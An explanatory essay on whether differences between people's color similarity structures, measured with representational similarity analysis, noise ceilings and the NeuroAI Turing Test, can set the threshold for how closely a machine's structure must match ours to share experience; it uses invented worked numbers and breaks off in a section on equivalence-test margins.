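# Differences between people as a threshold for how closely a machine's similarity structure must match ours

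## Similarity structures and the question of how close is close enough

A similarity structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among a set of items, such as colors, pitches or odors, for one person, group or machine. For most people, orange lies between red and yellow and far from blue. Psychologists have charted such patterns for more than a century, and neuroscientists now use them to compare brains with artificial neural networks. Some philosophers hold that the pattern determines what the experiences are like. If they are right, comparing patterns could help settle whether a machine's experiences, if it had any, would be like ours. But people's patterns differ, so no machine could match all of them exactly. One possible standard for how far a machine's pattern may differ from ours is how far people's patterns differ from one another.

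In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben, who both have ordinary color vision, look at patches of red, orange, yellow and green, two at a time. They rate how different each pair looks, from 0 (identical) to 10. A machine produces ratings for the same pairs.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red–orange | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| red–yellow | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| red–green | 9 | 9 | 8 |
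| orange–yellow | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| orange–green | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| yellow–green | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Ana and Ben disagree on four of the six pairs, each time by one point. The machine's ratings also never differ from Ben's by more than one point. Yet they put orange nearer to yellow than to red, while both people report the reverse. It is not obvious whether that reversal matters more than the small disagreements between Ana and Ben or is just another small disagreement.

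### From ratings to a map

Ana's six ratings fit into a square table with the colors along the top and down the side. This table, called a dissimilarity matrix, is the usual way to write a similarity structure in numbers.

| | red | orange | yellow | green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **red** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| **orange** | 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| **yellow** | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **green** | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

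*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the most basic type of table, which is symmetric about a diagonal of zeros, where each item is compared with itself. Researchers can fill the table with direct ratings, but Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, also list tasks in which people pick the odd one out of three items or arrange items so that similar ones lie together.

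The work of building a full similarity matrix for one person grows quickly with the number of items. Four colors make six pairs, and *n* colors make *n*(*n* − 1)/2. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied 93 colors, which make 4,371 pairs if each color is also paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled many people's answers and compared groups.

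Multidimensional scaling turns a matrix into a map by placing points, in as few dimensions as will do, so that the distances between them come close to the numbers in the matrix. Two dimensions are enough for Ana. With red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 2), yellow at (5, 5) and green at (9, 3), every distance falls within half a point of her rating. Only the distances carry information, so rotating or flipping the map makes no difference.

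### Comparing two structures

The standard way to compare two matrices is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the numbers in one half of one matrix with the corresponding numbers in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the numbers, when they cannot assume that the two sets of distances are linearly related. If Ben simply used the upper part of the scale more than Ana did, the order of his ratings would not change.

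With six pairs and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(6 × 35), where *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two matrices. Ana and Ben rank the pairs identically except that yellow–green and orange–yellow are swapped, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.94. The same formula gives 0.89 for the machine and Ben, and 0.77 for the machine and Ana.

A matrix can also be built from a system's internal activity instead of from ratings. If each neuron in a brain region supplies one coordinate, the region's response to a color is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The arrangement of these points is the similarity structure of the region's activity, called its representational geometry. An artificial network has one too, with its units in place of neurons. The analyst must choose how to measure distance, and software such as *THINGSvision*, which extracts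 the activity of artificial networks, offers several options. One popular choice is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which is not affected by how strong the activity is overall.

Nobody knows which unit of a network corresponds to which neuron, but RSA doesn't require this knowledge because it compares the distances within one system with the distances within the other. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could be similar even though the cities differ enormously in size.

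A brain area can also carry information about a stimulus without its geometry matching the similarities people perceive. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study of color in which researchers could tell which color a person was seeing most accurately from activity in V1, an early visual area. However, the geometry in V1 did not reflect how similar colors look to people, while the geometry in V4, a later area, did.

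Kriegeskorte and Kievit concede that rank correlation discards potentially important geometric information. RSA also assumes that one system's red corresponds to the other's. A stricter method, unsupervised alignment, withholds the labels and matches items using only the relations within each system. The matching rate is the share of items paired with their counterparts. The two methods can give very different results. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a comparison between people and GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI. The ratings of participants with atypical color vision correlated with GPT-4's at 0.67, but alignment paired only about 1 percent of the colors correctly. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular measure, and 0.77 alone doesn't show whether two structures are close.

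Differences between people are a natural standard for judging the machine. Suppose that Cleo, who also has ordinary color vision, has a similarity structure that correlates with Ana's at only 0.71. The machine's correlates with Ana's at 0.77, so it is closer than Cleo's, and it seems odd to fault the machine for a distance that we accept in Cleo. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that a correct model could reach on a given set of data. But they do so to test models of the brain and of behavior, and the calculation does not measure what it is like to see red.

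### Structuralism about experience

The link to experience comes from structuralism, the philosophical view that an experience's place in a structure of relations to other experiences fixes its character, or what it is like to have it. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) quotes the philosopher Austen Clark's description of orange as something like a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. Structuralists think a complete description of this kind would capture everything about the character of experiencing orange. On the traditional view, orange has a quality of its own, which a person could know without ever seeing another color.

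Structuralists differ in how much they assert. Fink and colleagues are sympathetic to the full metaphysical claim but argue mainly for the methodological claim that science can identify experiences by their location in a structure, whatever else may be true of them. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre, 2022) defends the full metaphysical claim.

Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, gives structuralism a formal test based on reshuffling the items in a structure. If any reshuffling that moves at least one item preserves all the relations, then at least two items occupy equivalent positions, and the relations do not distinguish them. If none does, each item has a position of its own, and structuralism holds for that domain. Ana's four colors pass because her six ratings are all different. Four colors at the corners of a perfect square would fail, since a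 quarter turn moves each color to its neighbor's corner and leaves every distance unchanged. Passing this test does not establish everything that Lyre wants because, as Fink and colleagues acknowledge, a believer in intrinsic qualities can accept that each color has a unique position and still deny that the position makes the color look the way it does.

According to structuralism, the whole structure determines each experience, so a difference in one part affects all the others. This makes it pressing to ask how closely two structures must match. Lyre compares the structure to an elastic web, in which adding or removing a single node or link can shift large parts of the web or all of it. On this account, people with red–green color blindness experience every color differently from other people, not just red and green. Lyre applies the same idea to changes within one person's life. As hearing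 declines with age, a pitch that used to sound at most high comes to sound very high, and people typically do not notice because the whole web has shifted.

Strictly applied, this means Ana and Ben share none of the four color experiences, because their structures differ, even though they give identical ratings to two of the pairs, red–green and orange–green. Real people differ too. Morrison (2017), in *Perceptual Variation and Structuralism*, describes experiments in which people turn a knob until a patch looks pure yellow, without a hint of green or red. Each person reliably returns to the same setting, but the setting varies from person to person. If sharing an experience required exactly the same structure, almost no two people would share one.

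Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a parallel objection to the theory that a word's meaning depends on all the other words in the language. If that theory were true, they argued, speakers could not reliably share meanings. Fink and colleagues reply that the objection fails against structuralism about experience. Nervous systems develop differently, so we should expect experiences to vary, and without a person's full structure we can only approximate what that person is experiencing. This is a fair defense of structuralism, but it implies that the everyday belief that two people see a tomato in the same way is at best approximately true. Anyone who wants to keep that belief has to say how good the approximation must be. This requires a tolerance threshold, which is the largest structural difference at which two systems still count as alike for a stated purpose.

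Kawakita and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to do without some tolerance for mismatch. They treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they conjecture that people whose structures do not map exactly onto each other have different experiences. When they aligned two groups with ordinary color vision, an average of 51 percent of the 93 colors were paired correctly, compared with 1.1 percent expected by chance. They took this to imply that red for one person with ordinary color vision is "relationally equivalent" to red for another. That may well be sensible, since a set of 93 colors contains many near neighbors, but it already allows for some mismatch.

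Small differences between people would affect fewer of their experiences on a more modest view of how structure enters experience. Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of the idea. In the whole-structure version, an experience is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is relative to everything else on the screen, so changing a distant part of the map changes the dot's content. In the modest version, people experience only the relations among things they are experiencing at the moment, so a difference between Ana's orange and Ben's need not affect how red and green look to them when no orange is in view. Anyone comparing Ana with Ben while both look at something orange still has to decide how much difference to allow.

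### Whether there is experience, and what it would be like

Whether a system has any experience is a separate question from what its experience would be like if it had any. A spreadsheet containing Ana's six numbers correlates perfectly with Ana, but nobody thinks it sees colors. Lyre states explicitly that structuralism addresses only the character of experience and not when a mental state is conscious. Most current theories of consciousness have the opposite emphasis. Kleiner observes that they aim at a yes-or-no classification of what a system consciously experiences and leave the character of experience as a whole vague or unaddressed.

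Large language models can generate color similarity structures that match those of ordinary perceivers, but the philosopher Keith Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that it does not follow that the models have conscious color experiences. Nor does a mismatch show that a machine lacks conscious experience, since color-blind people have a similarity structure unlike the majority's and plainly have visual experiences.

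So a threshold on structure can only settle whether a machine's color experience, if it has any, is close enough to ours in character. That judgment also depends on measuring the right structure. Kawakita and colleagues warn that similarity judgments may draw on concepts and other knowledge besides experience. This is a greater worry for a language model, which could have learned from text alone that orange resembles red. Looking at internal activity instead of ratings avoids that problem but requires assuming that the structure of the activity mirrors the structure of experience. Lyre holds that this is true of neural activity, but extending the claim to artificial networks takes a further argument.

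There are three main views of what the differences between people let us conclude about a machine's experience. One extends to experience the standard that neuroscientists apply to models of the brain, so that a machine passes if it differs from people no more than they differ from one another. A stricter view holds that the differences between people are already differences in experience, so a machine could fall well inside the human range and still not share the experience of any particular person. A third view holds that no closeness of structure can show shared experience, because two systems might match in every relation between qualities and still differ in the qualities themselves.

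## How a noise ceiling is calculated and what it measures

The first view takes its standard, the noise ceiling, from neuroscience. Suppose a model of color vision correlates with people's dissimilarity matrices at only 0.6. The model may be wrong, the measurements may be noisy, or people may differ so much that no single matrix could fit them all. A noise ceiling lets researchers compare 0.6 with the best achievable score instead of with 1.

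### The upper and lower bounds

The usual procedure in RSA comes from *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, and Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, explain its logic in more detail. It has four steps:

1. Collect a dissimilarity matrix from each person for the same items.
2. Correlate the model's matrix with each person's matrix. The average of these correlations is the model's score.
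3. Average everyone's matrices, then correlate this group average with each person's matrix. The average of these correlations is the upper bound.
4. Repeat step 3, but leave each person out of the group average before comparing it with that person's matrix. The result is the lower bound.

Before averaging, researchers put the matrices on a common scale. For a Spearman correlation, they convert each person's numbers to ranks, and for the ordinary Pearson correlation, they give each person's numbers the same mean and spread. The group average then has the highest average correlation with the individual matrices that any matrix can have, so no model can exceed the upper bound.

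A real study would need more people than Ana and Ben, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The average of their rankings correlates with each person's ranking at 0.99, which is the upper bound. For the lower bound, each person's ranking is compared with the average of everyone else's. Here that is just the other person's ranking, so the lower bound is the correlation between the two, 0.94. The machine's correlations with the two rankings average 0.83, which is below the noise ceiling.

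The "true model" in this procedure is the matrix that the whole group shares. Its expected score lies between the two bounds. In step 3, the group average is expected to score higher than the true model because it includes each person's own quirks and measurement errors, so it fits that person a little too well. In step 4, it no longer includes that person's data, but it still comes from a limited number of people. It therefore keeps some of their quirks and errors and is expected to score lower than the true model, which has none. On a particular set of data, the true model can still score below the lower bound by chance.

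Not every study reports both bounds. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* compares artificial networks with brain activity recorded while people listened to 165 sounds. It plots only the lower bound, next to the networks' uncorrected scores.

The toolbox paper also advises researchers to look for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and to improve the experiment if the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. Schütt and colleagues put the second point in statistical terms, saying that researchers cannot use the data to reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling and would need more data to reveal any remaining faults.

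A low ceiling can be easy to reach. In *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* (2025), a model based on the participants' task had a correlation of 0.24 with activity in the right premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement. The ceiling ran from 0.23 to 0.31, so the model reached it. This is weak evidence that the model describes the region well, because a model with serious faults could have done the same.

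### Shared structure, personal structure and noise

A simple model shows what a ceiling is made of. Suppose each person's matrix is the sum of three independent parts:

- a part that everyone shares, with variance C
- a stable part peculiar to that person, with variance U
- measurement noise, with variance E

Variance here means how much the numbers vary across pairs of items. In this invented example, C is 0.5, U is 0.2 and E is 0.3, which add up to 1. This kind of model is old and common. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) applies a version of it to language models, treating the result of each training run as a shared component plus a deviation specific to that run.

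The correlation between two matrices is their shared variance divided by the square root of the product of their total variances. Two people's matrices share only C, so they correlate at 0.50. Two matrices from the same person, tested twice, share C and U, so they correlate at 0.70, which is the retest reliability. The exact shared structure has a total variance of C and shares all of it with each person's matrix, so the two correlate at 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71.

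Each person's similarity structure correlates more strongly with the shared structure than with any other person's. Ana and Ben each depart from the shared structure in a different way, and both departures lower the correlation between them. Only Ana's own departure lowers her correlation with the shared structure.

An average of many people has nearly the same advantage, because their peculiarities and errors tend to cancel out. The average of *k* people has a variance of C + (U + E)/*k*. In a study of 11 people, the average of ten correlates with the person left out at 0.5/√0.55 = 0.67, which is the lower bound. The average of all 11 correlates with each of them at 0.74, which is the upper bound. The true value is 0.71.

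With 101 people, the bounds would narrow to 0.70 and 0.71. Adding people makes the estimate of the ceiling more precise but does not raise the ceiling. Reducing the noise would raise it, but to no more than 0.85, because people would still differ even with no noise. The name "noise ceiling" is therefore a little misleading when the data come from different people, since real differences between them also help keep the ceiling below 1.

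The 0.71 is the square root of 0.50, the correlation between two people, and the same relationship holds generally in the model. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, warn that researchers often leave out the square root and treat the correlation between two halves of their data as the highest correlation a model could achieve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* gives the share of the explainable variance that a predictor captures as its squared correlation divided by the reliability. In the example, a model that scores 0.50 would appear to reach the ceiling if the square root were left out, but it captures only 0.25/0.50, or half, of the explainable variance.

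But 0.50 is also how well people match each other. A twelfth person who took the model's place would be expected to score 0.50, well below the lower bound of 0.67, and nobody would conclude that this person's color vision wasn't human. The ceiling is a standard for theories of what the group has in common, not for individuals. Reaching it is therefore much harder than matching people as closely as they match each other.

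### How far a machine can deviate and still pass

Now suppose a machine has the whole shared structure plus a deviation of its own, with variance M. It gives the same output every time, so its matrix contains no noise, and its deviation is unrelated to anyone's personal part. Its correlation with a person is

C / √((C + M)(C + U + E)),

while the correlation between two people is

C / (C + U + E).

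The machine matches people at least as well as they match each other when C + M is at most C + U + E. C cancels, so the machine passes if M is at most U + E.

In the example, the machine's deviation can be as large as 0.5, although people's real deviations are only 0.2. This is because a comparison between two people includes noise from both, while a comparison between a person and the machine includes noise only from the person. The machine's real differences can therefore be larger by enough to make up for the missing noise.

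The standard remedy is to correct for unreliability. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes language models' answers, gives the usual formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. On one test, this square root was at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore have produced an observed correlation of at least 0.22, so noise alone could not explain the near-zero correlations in the data.

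The analyst corrects a correlation by dividing it by the same factor. Each person's reliability is 0.70, so the correlation between two people rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. (Its closeness to the earlier 0.71 is a coincidence.) The machine's reliability is 1, so its correlation with a person is divided only by √0.70. After correction, the machine matches people as well as they match each other only if M is at most U, which is 0.2.

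| Compared with a person | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Machine, M = 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Machine, M = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Machine, M = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Machine, M = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Without the correction, noisier data make the test easier to pass, so a machine that fails could pass if the laboratory used a worse scanner. If the noise doubled to 0.6, two people would correlate at only 0.38, and a machine with a deviation of 0.8 would correlate with a person just as well. With the correction, the limit on the machine's deviation stays at 0.2 however noisy the data are.

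The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, a retest makes the data look more reliable than they are. In the example, an estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.70 would raise the machine's allowance from 0.2 to 0.35.

Reaching the noise ceiling is a third test, and the strictest. A machine scores as high as the lower bound in a study of *n* people only if its deviation is at most (U + E)/(*n* − 1), which is 0.05 with 11 people. For the same data, the limit is therefore 0.5 if the machine has to match people as well as their noisy data match each other, 0.2 if it has to do so after correction for noise, and 0.05 if it has to do as well as the averaged data of ten people. A claim that a machine falls "within human variation" means little unless its author specifies which limit applies.

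All three limits depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that people's peculiarities are independent, but they may not be, since people with the same type of color blindness deviate in similar ways. It also treats a deviation as a single amount, regardless of which pairs of items it affects, so a limit on M would not distinguish the earlier machine's misplaced orange from an equal amount of deviation spread harmlessly over many pairs.

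### Testing one person twice and comparing different people

Researchers also calculate ceilings from repeated trials with a single person, where only E keeps the ceiling below 1. The best possible prediction of Ana's matrix would include her personal part as well as the shared part, and it would correlate with one measurement of her at √0.70, or 0.84. A ceiling calculated across people is 0.71 because both U and E lower it. Both numbers are called noise ceilings, although the second also reflects differences between people.

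*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports noise ceilings both between people and within one person. More than 12,000 people picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. The ceiling for predicting a choice from other people's choices was about 68 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When the same person saw the same three objects again, the ceiling was about 86 percent. The researchers' model predicted 64 percent of choices, close to the ceiling between people but far below the ceiling within one person.

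Much of the disagreement between people in this task may therefore reflect stable individual differences. But Hebart and colleagues caution that 86 percent is an upper bound, because the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other trials and some participants may have remembered their earlier choices. The true retest figure is probably lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

Brain activity also provides evidence that similarity structure differs from person to person. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* compares activity in two regions of the temporal lobe with participants' reports of how similar objects looked. The activity predicted a person's own reports better than it predicted someone else's, so the differences between the reports can't have been only noise.

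Retesting separates U from E, but E has more than one source. *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026), a study of how people learn to use new cues to depth, distinguishes measurement noise from changes within a person, such as shifts in alertness or attention. Both make a person's results vary between sessions, while stable differences between people persist. To isolate the stable differences, the researchers tested the same participants in two sessions with no training in between.

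Treating both sources as noise usually does no harm when testing a model of the brain. It matters more when someone uses the corrected numbers as a standard for experience, which none of these studies does. If colors really look slightly different to Ana when she is tired, the correction removes a real difference in her experience along with the measurement errors. A retest cannot show how much of E comes from real differences like this.

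### How accurate the estimates are

*Methods for computing the maximum performance* (2019) reports that two common ways of estimating a noise ceiling gave similar results and came close to the true value in a variety of simulations. Newer work by Maier and colleagues (November 2026) is less reassuring when the data come from different people.

Maier and colleagues study encoding models, which predict the response at each recording site in the brain, rather than RSA. Researchers often fit these models to each person separately, so the model should also predict the stable ways that person differs from others. Under the three-part model, the true ceiling for an encoding model fitted this way is 0.84, not 0.71.

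One study derived formulas for four common noise-ceiling estimators, checked them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and compared the results with three real datasets. Two datasets came from fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, and one from EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp. The estimators work well when one person sees the same things repeatedly and responds the same way each time. For responses averaged over trials, the ceiling can be estimated without systematic error if the recording is long enough. For single trials, one estimator approaches the ceiling from below and another usually approaches it from above.

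When the trials come from different people, all four estimators tend to underestimate the noise ceiling. The shortfall shrinks for averaged responses as more people take part, but it remains for single trials. One estimator, which correlates each person's data with an average that includes that person, has been used as an upper bound. In simulations designed to resemble brain scans of people watching an episode of *Sherlock*, it fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people.

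In the three-part model, the group's average approaches the shared structure as the group grows, and that structure correlates with each person at 0.71. But a model fitted to one person can also learn that person's peculiarities and reach 0.84, so the group average gives too low a ceiling for such a model. Maier and colleagues also examined a fifth method, which predicts one person's responses from everyone else's and extrapolates to an infinitely large group. It too tends to give ceilings that are too low, which they think may explain why published models often score above the ceiling.

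Dividing a model's score by an underestimated ceiling makes the model look better than it is. A raw score of 0.60 is 85 percent of 0.71 but only 71 percent of 0.84. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. With a lower bound of 0.71, the range would be 0.60 to 0.85.

This bias does not affect RSA, because an RSA model usually makes one prediction for everybody. The two bounds in the standard procedure are still sound for their purpose. But whether 0.71 is the right ceiling or too low depends on whether the model is supposed to predict what is peculiar to each person, and we can't settle that with statistics. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that when judging whether a model is "brain-like", only the signals that most people share should count, and the true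 ceiling would be lower.

### From a ceiling to an acceptable difference

Even an accurate ceiling applies only to the items in the experiment. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, start from the puzzling finding that very different models all come close to the ceiling when people judge randomly chosen faces. They compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training. The networks did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's judgments of random faces seen from the front. The researchers also searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, the networks differed clearly in how well they matched people's judgments, and the gap between the best network and the ceiling widened.

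A machine that does well on an arbitrary set of colors could fail in the same way on a better-chosen set. Some agreement is also easy to reach. Schütt and colleagues point out that correlations tend to be positive even between very different systems, because physically very similar things tend to be similar in all of them. For example, two nearly identical reds will be close together in almost any system that responds to color.

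A ceiling therefore limits what we can learn about a model from a set of data. It rises when the measurements improve and shifts when the items change, even if the people and the machine stay the same. A tolerance threshold for experience should not depend on the quality of the scanner. Correcting for noise removes this dependence and leaves U, which reflects how much people really differ. But how much people differ and how much difference is acceptable are separate questions. For example, blood types vary among normal people, and a transfusion between two of them can be fatal. The calculation alone cannot connect the two questions. The NeuroAI Turing Test, a proposal to judge models of the brain by the distances between brains, connects them by argument.

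## The view that human differences set the bar for machines

On the first view, the tolerance threshold comes from the human spread, the distribution of distances between people's similarity structures. If Ana and Ben share the experience of red despite small differences between their structures, it seems fair to require no closer match from a machine.

The best argument for this rule is that the alternatives look worse. Suppose a machine's similarity structure had to correlate with Ana's at 0.99. Ben's correlates with hers at only 0.94, so he would fail. Anyone who sets this standard must either deny that Ben shares Ana's experience of color or explain why a machine has to be closer to Ana than Ben is. A looser standard, such as 0.60, would let Ben pass but seems arbitrary, because nothing about seeing color favors 0.60 over 0.50 or 0.65. The spread among people is at least a measurable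 fact about those whose experience is in question.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Neuroscientists already have a detailed rule of this kind for judging models of the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that researchers who model the brain with artificial networks have never agreed on when a model counts as brain-like. Many papers put the similarity between one brain and another in a supplement and emphasize how far models fall short of a typically higher figure, the noise ceiling calculated within each participant.

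The name comes from Alan Turing, who proposed asking whether a machine's behavior is indistinguishable from a person's, rather than whether the machine can think. Feather and colleagues require internal activity to be indistinguishable as well, because very different internal processes can produce the same behavior. Researchers who model a single brain area can apply the test to that area's activity alone.

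Let Xᵢ stand for the responses of person or animal *i* to a set of stimuli, and Xₘ for the model's responses to the same stimuli. Once the researchers have chosen a way to measure the distance between two sets of responses, they collect two sets of distances:

- Δ(organism) = {dist(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every *i* ≠ *j*}, the distances between one organism and another
- Δ(model) = {dist(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every *i*}, the distances between the model and each organism

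Ten people give 45 distances between people and ten between the model and a person. After correcting for noise, which would otherwise inflate the tolerance, the researchers compare the two sets with a two-sample test. This estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. The model passes if it meets two conditions:

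1. The test does not reject the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution, at a chosen significance level such as 0.05.
2. A statistic such as the difference in means or medians indicates that the model's distances are not systematically larger than the distances between organisms, or otherwise different from them.

If "otherwise different" is taken literally, a model that is closer to each person than people are to one another would also fail the test. That would be a strange reason to deny that a machine shares our experience, so anyone who adapts the test for experience should probably drop this part.

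Feather and colleagues also suggest a stricter requirement for models that explain why individuals differ. For example, a researcher might train the same network many times from different random starting points and treat each result as a different individual. These copies should then vary much as real animals do. If they were nearly identical, the network would fail the requirement, however close each copy was to a brain. This requirement makes sense for a theory of how brains vary, but it seems irrelevant to experience, since whether one machine shares Ana's red shouldn't depend on how much its copies differ from it.

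### From models of the brain to experience

The NeuroAI Turing Test is a standard for models of the brain. Feather and colleagues present it that way, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise cites it as a clear statement of the goal of modeling the brain with artificial networks. To conclude that a machine that passes would share our experience, one needs three further premises:

1. Ana and Ben share the character of their color experiences.
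2. The similarity structure that researchers measure fixes that character.
3. If a structural difference of a certain size does not prevent two people from sharing the character of an experience, a difference of the same size does not prevent a person and a machine from sharing it, provided the machine has experiences at all.

Critics object to all three premises. Only the premise about size turns a fact about people into a standard for machines, and a neuroscientist who wants a good model of the brain does not need that premise.

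The problem with that premise is that differences of the same size can be of different kinds, and some kinds may be acceptable when others are not. The machine's ratings are as close to Ben's as Ana's are, but only the machine misplaces orange. People's structures may vary in just a few ways, such as where pure yellow falls, and a machine could deviate by the same amount in a way that no person does.

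### Letting brains determine which differences to ignore

One response is to find out how brains differ from one another and to overlook only those kinds of difference in a machine. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) do something like this for models of the brain in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They look for the right way to translate one brain's activity into another's.

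The strictest translation pairs each neuron in one brain with exactly one neuron in the other. That can't work perfectly between people, because one person's neocortex may contain up to twice as many neurons as another's. A linear translation is more flexible, since it predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons in the other brain. A large neural network trained to translate would be more flexible still.

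Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset, as one-to-one pairings are of linear mappings. The researcher then uses the same class to compare a model with a brain in both directions, because any two real brains should be able to predict each other. A model with many extra features might predict a brain very well even though the brain could not predict the model.

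Thobani and colleagues couldn't search every possible class of mapping, so they compared several common methods in three populations. The first consisted of copies of one artificial network trained from different random starting points. Linear mappings between copies worked only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function, a curve that each unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. When the researchers undid this curve, applied a linear mapping and then reapplied the curve, the predictions improved substantially. A more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, did not do substantially better.

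The same approach also beat plain linear mapping in recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 visual stimuli. It did not noticeably improve on linear mapping in people who viewed 1,000 images in a brain scanner, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect. Matching individual neurons or scanner measurements did worst in both mice and people.

The researchers also found that several networks predicted human brain activity about equally well, but that brain activity predicted some networks' responses clearly better than others'. The networks it predicted best were trained so that neighboring units respond alike, as neighboring neurons in the visual cortex tend to.

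This is a sensible way to choose a measure for brain models, although Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that random starting points may be nothing like the real sources of variation between brains. The same caveat applies to the requirement that a model's copies vary as animals do.

A more basic problem for a structuralist is that the best mapping the researchers found between human brains is linear, and linear mappings need not preserve similarity structure. For example, Ana's color map has red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 2) and yellow at (5, 5). If the map is squashed to a fifth of its length along the direction from orange to yellow, the distance from orange to yellow falls from 5 to 1, while the distance from orange to red falls only from 2.24 to 1.08. Orange is now nearer to yellow than to red, which is the machine's mistake. But a linear mapping can undo the squashing exactly, so each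 map can still be predicted perfectly from the other.

Thobani and colleagues chose this kind of measure because they want to predict neural activity, whereas RSA only compares summaries of it. A structuralist could borrow the idea but would have to apply it to similarity structures, by looking for the smallest set of distortions that turns one person's structure into another's. A machine would pass only if the distortions that turn a person's structure into the machine's belonged to that set.

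### Passing for lack of evidence

A model can also pass the NeuroAI Turing Test because the data are poor. Suppose a study includes only Ana, Ben and Cleo. It yields three distances between people and three between the machine and a person. A rank-sum test, one of the tests that Feather and colleagues suggest, uses only the order of these six numbers, and there are 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three. Even if the machine is farther from every person than any two people are from each other, which is the most extreme result possible, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore can't reject any machine at the 0.05 level, even one that gives random answers. A comparison of means should still rule out that machine, but Feather and colleagues do not specify how much larger its mean distance has to be to count as systematically larger.

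They anticipate the complaint that their test is too lenient. They reply that the problem is limited data, and that researchers should check how agreement between animals changes as they record more neurons, show more stimuli or repeat each stimulus more often. If agreement levels off below 1, the remaining gap reflects real individual differences.

In mouse visual cortex, an extrapolation under several measures suggested that agreement between animals would approach 1.0 as the number of recorded neurons grew. Recording more neurons would therefore allow a sharper test of models of the mouse brain. If the same were true of people, much of the apparent difference between them would come from incomplete recording, and the tolerance left for a machine would be close to zero.

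Failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one, and more data alone won't correct that inference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) illustrate the mistake in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference between the groups is not significant (*p* = 0.28), but if any difference of more than three beats per minute matters, the data are inconclusive, because they do not rule out a difference that large.

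Tomek and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher assumes that two groups differ unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests two hypotheses, one that the true difference lies outside the margin on one side and one that it lies outside on the other. The researcher concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the data reject both. At the usual 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin.

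The three-part model from the discussion of noise ceilings illustrates the difference. After correction for noise, people correlated with one another at 0.71, and a machine with a deviation of 0.5 correlated with them at 0.60, so it should fail. Suppose a small study estimates this shortfall correctly, at 0.11, but with a standard error of 0.08. A test of difference won't reject the machine, because the shortfall is not significant, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 won't accept it. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.24, so the machine might be as close to people as they are to one another or much farther away.

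### Where the margin would come from

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying the margin in advance. Otherwise a researcher could look at the results and choose a margin that lets the machine pass. But the purpose of using differences between people as the threshold was to avoid picking a number.

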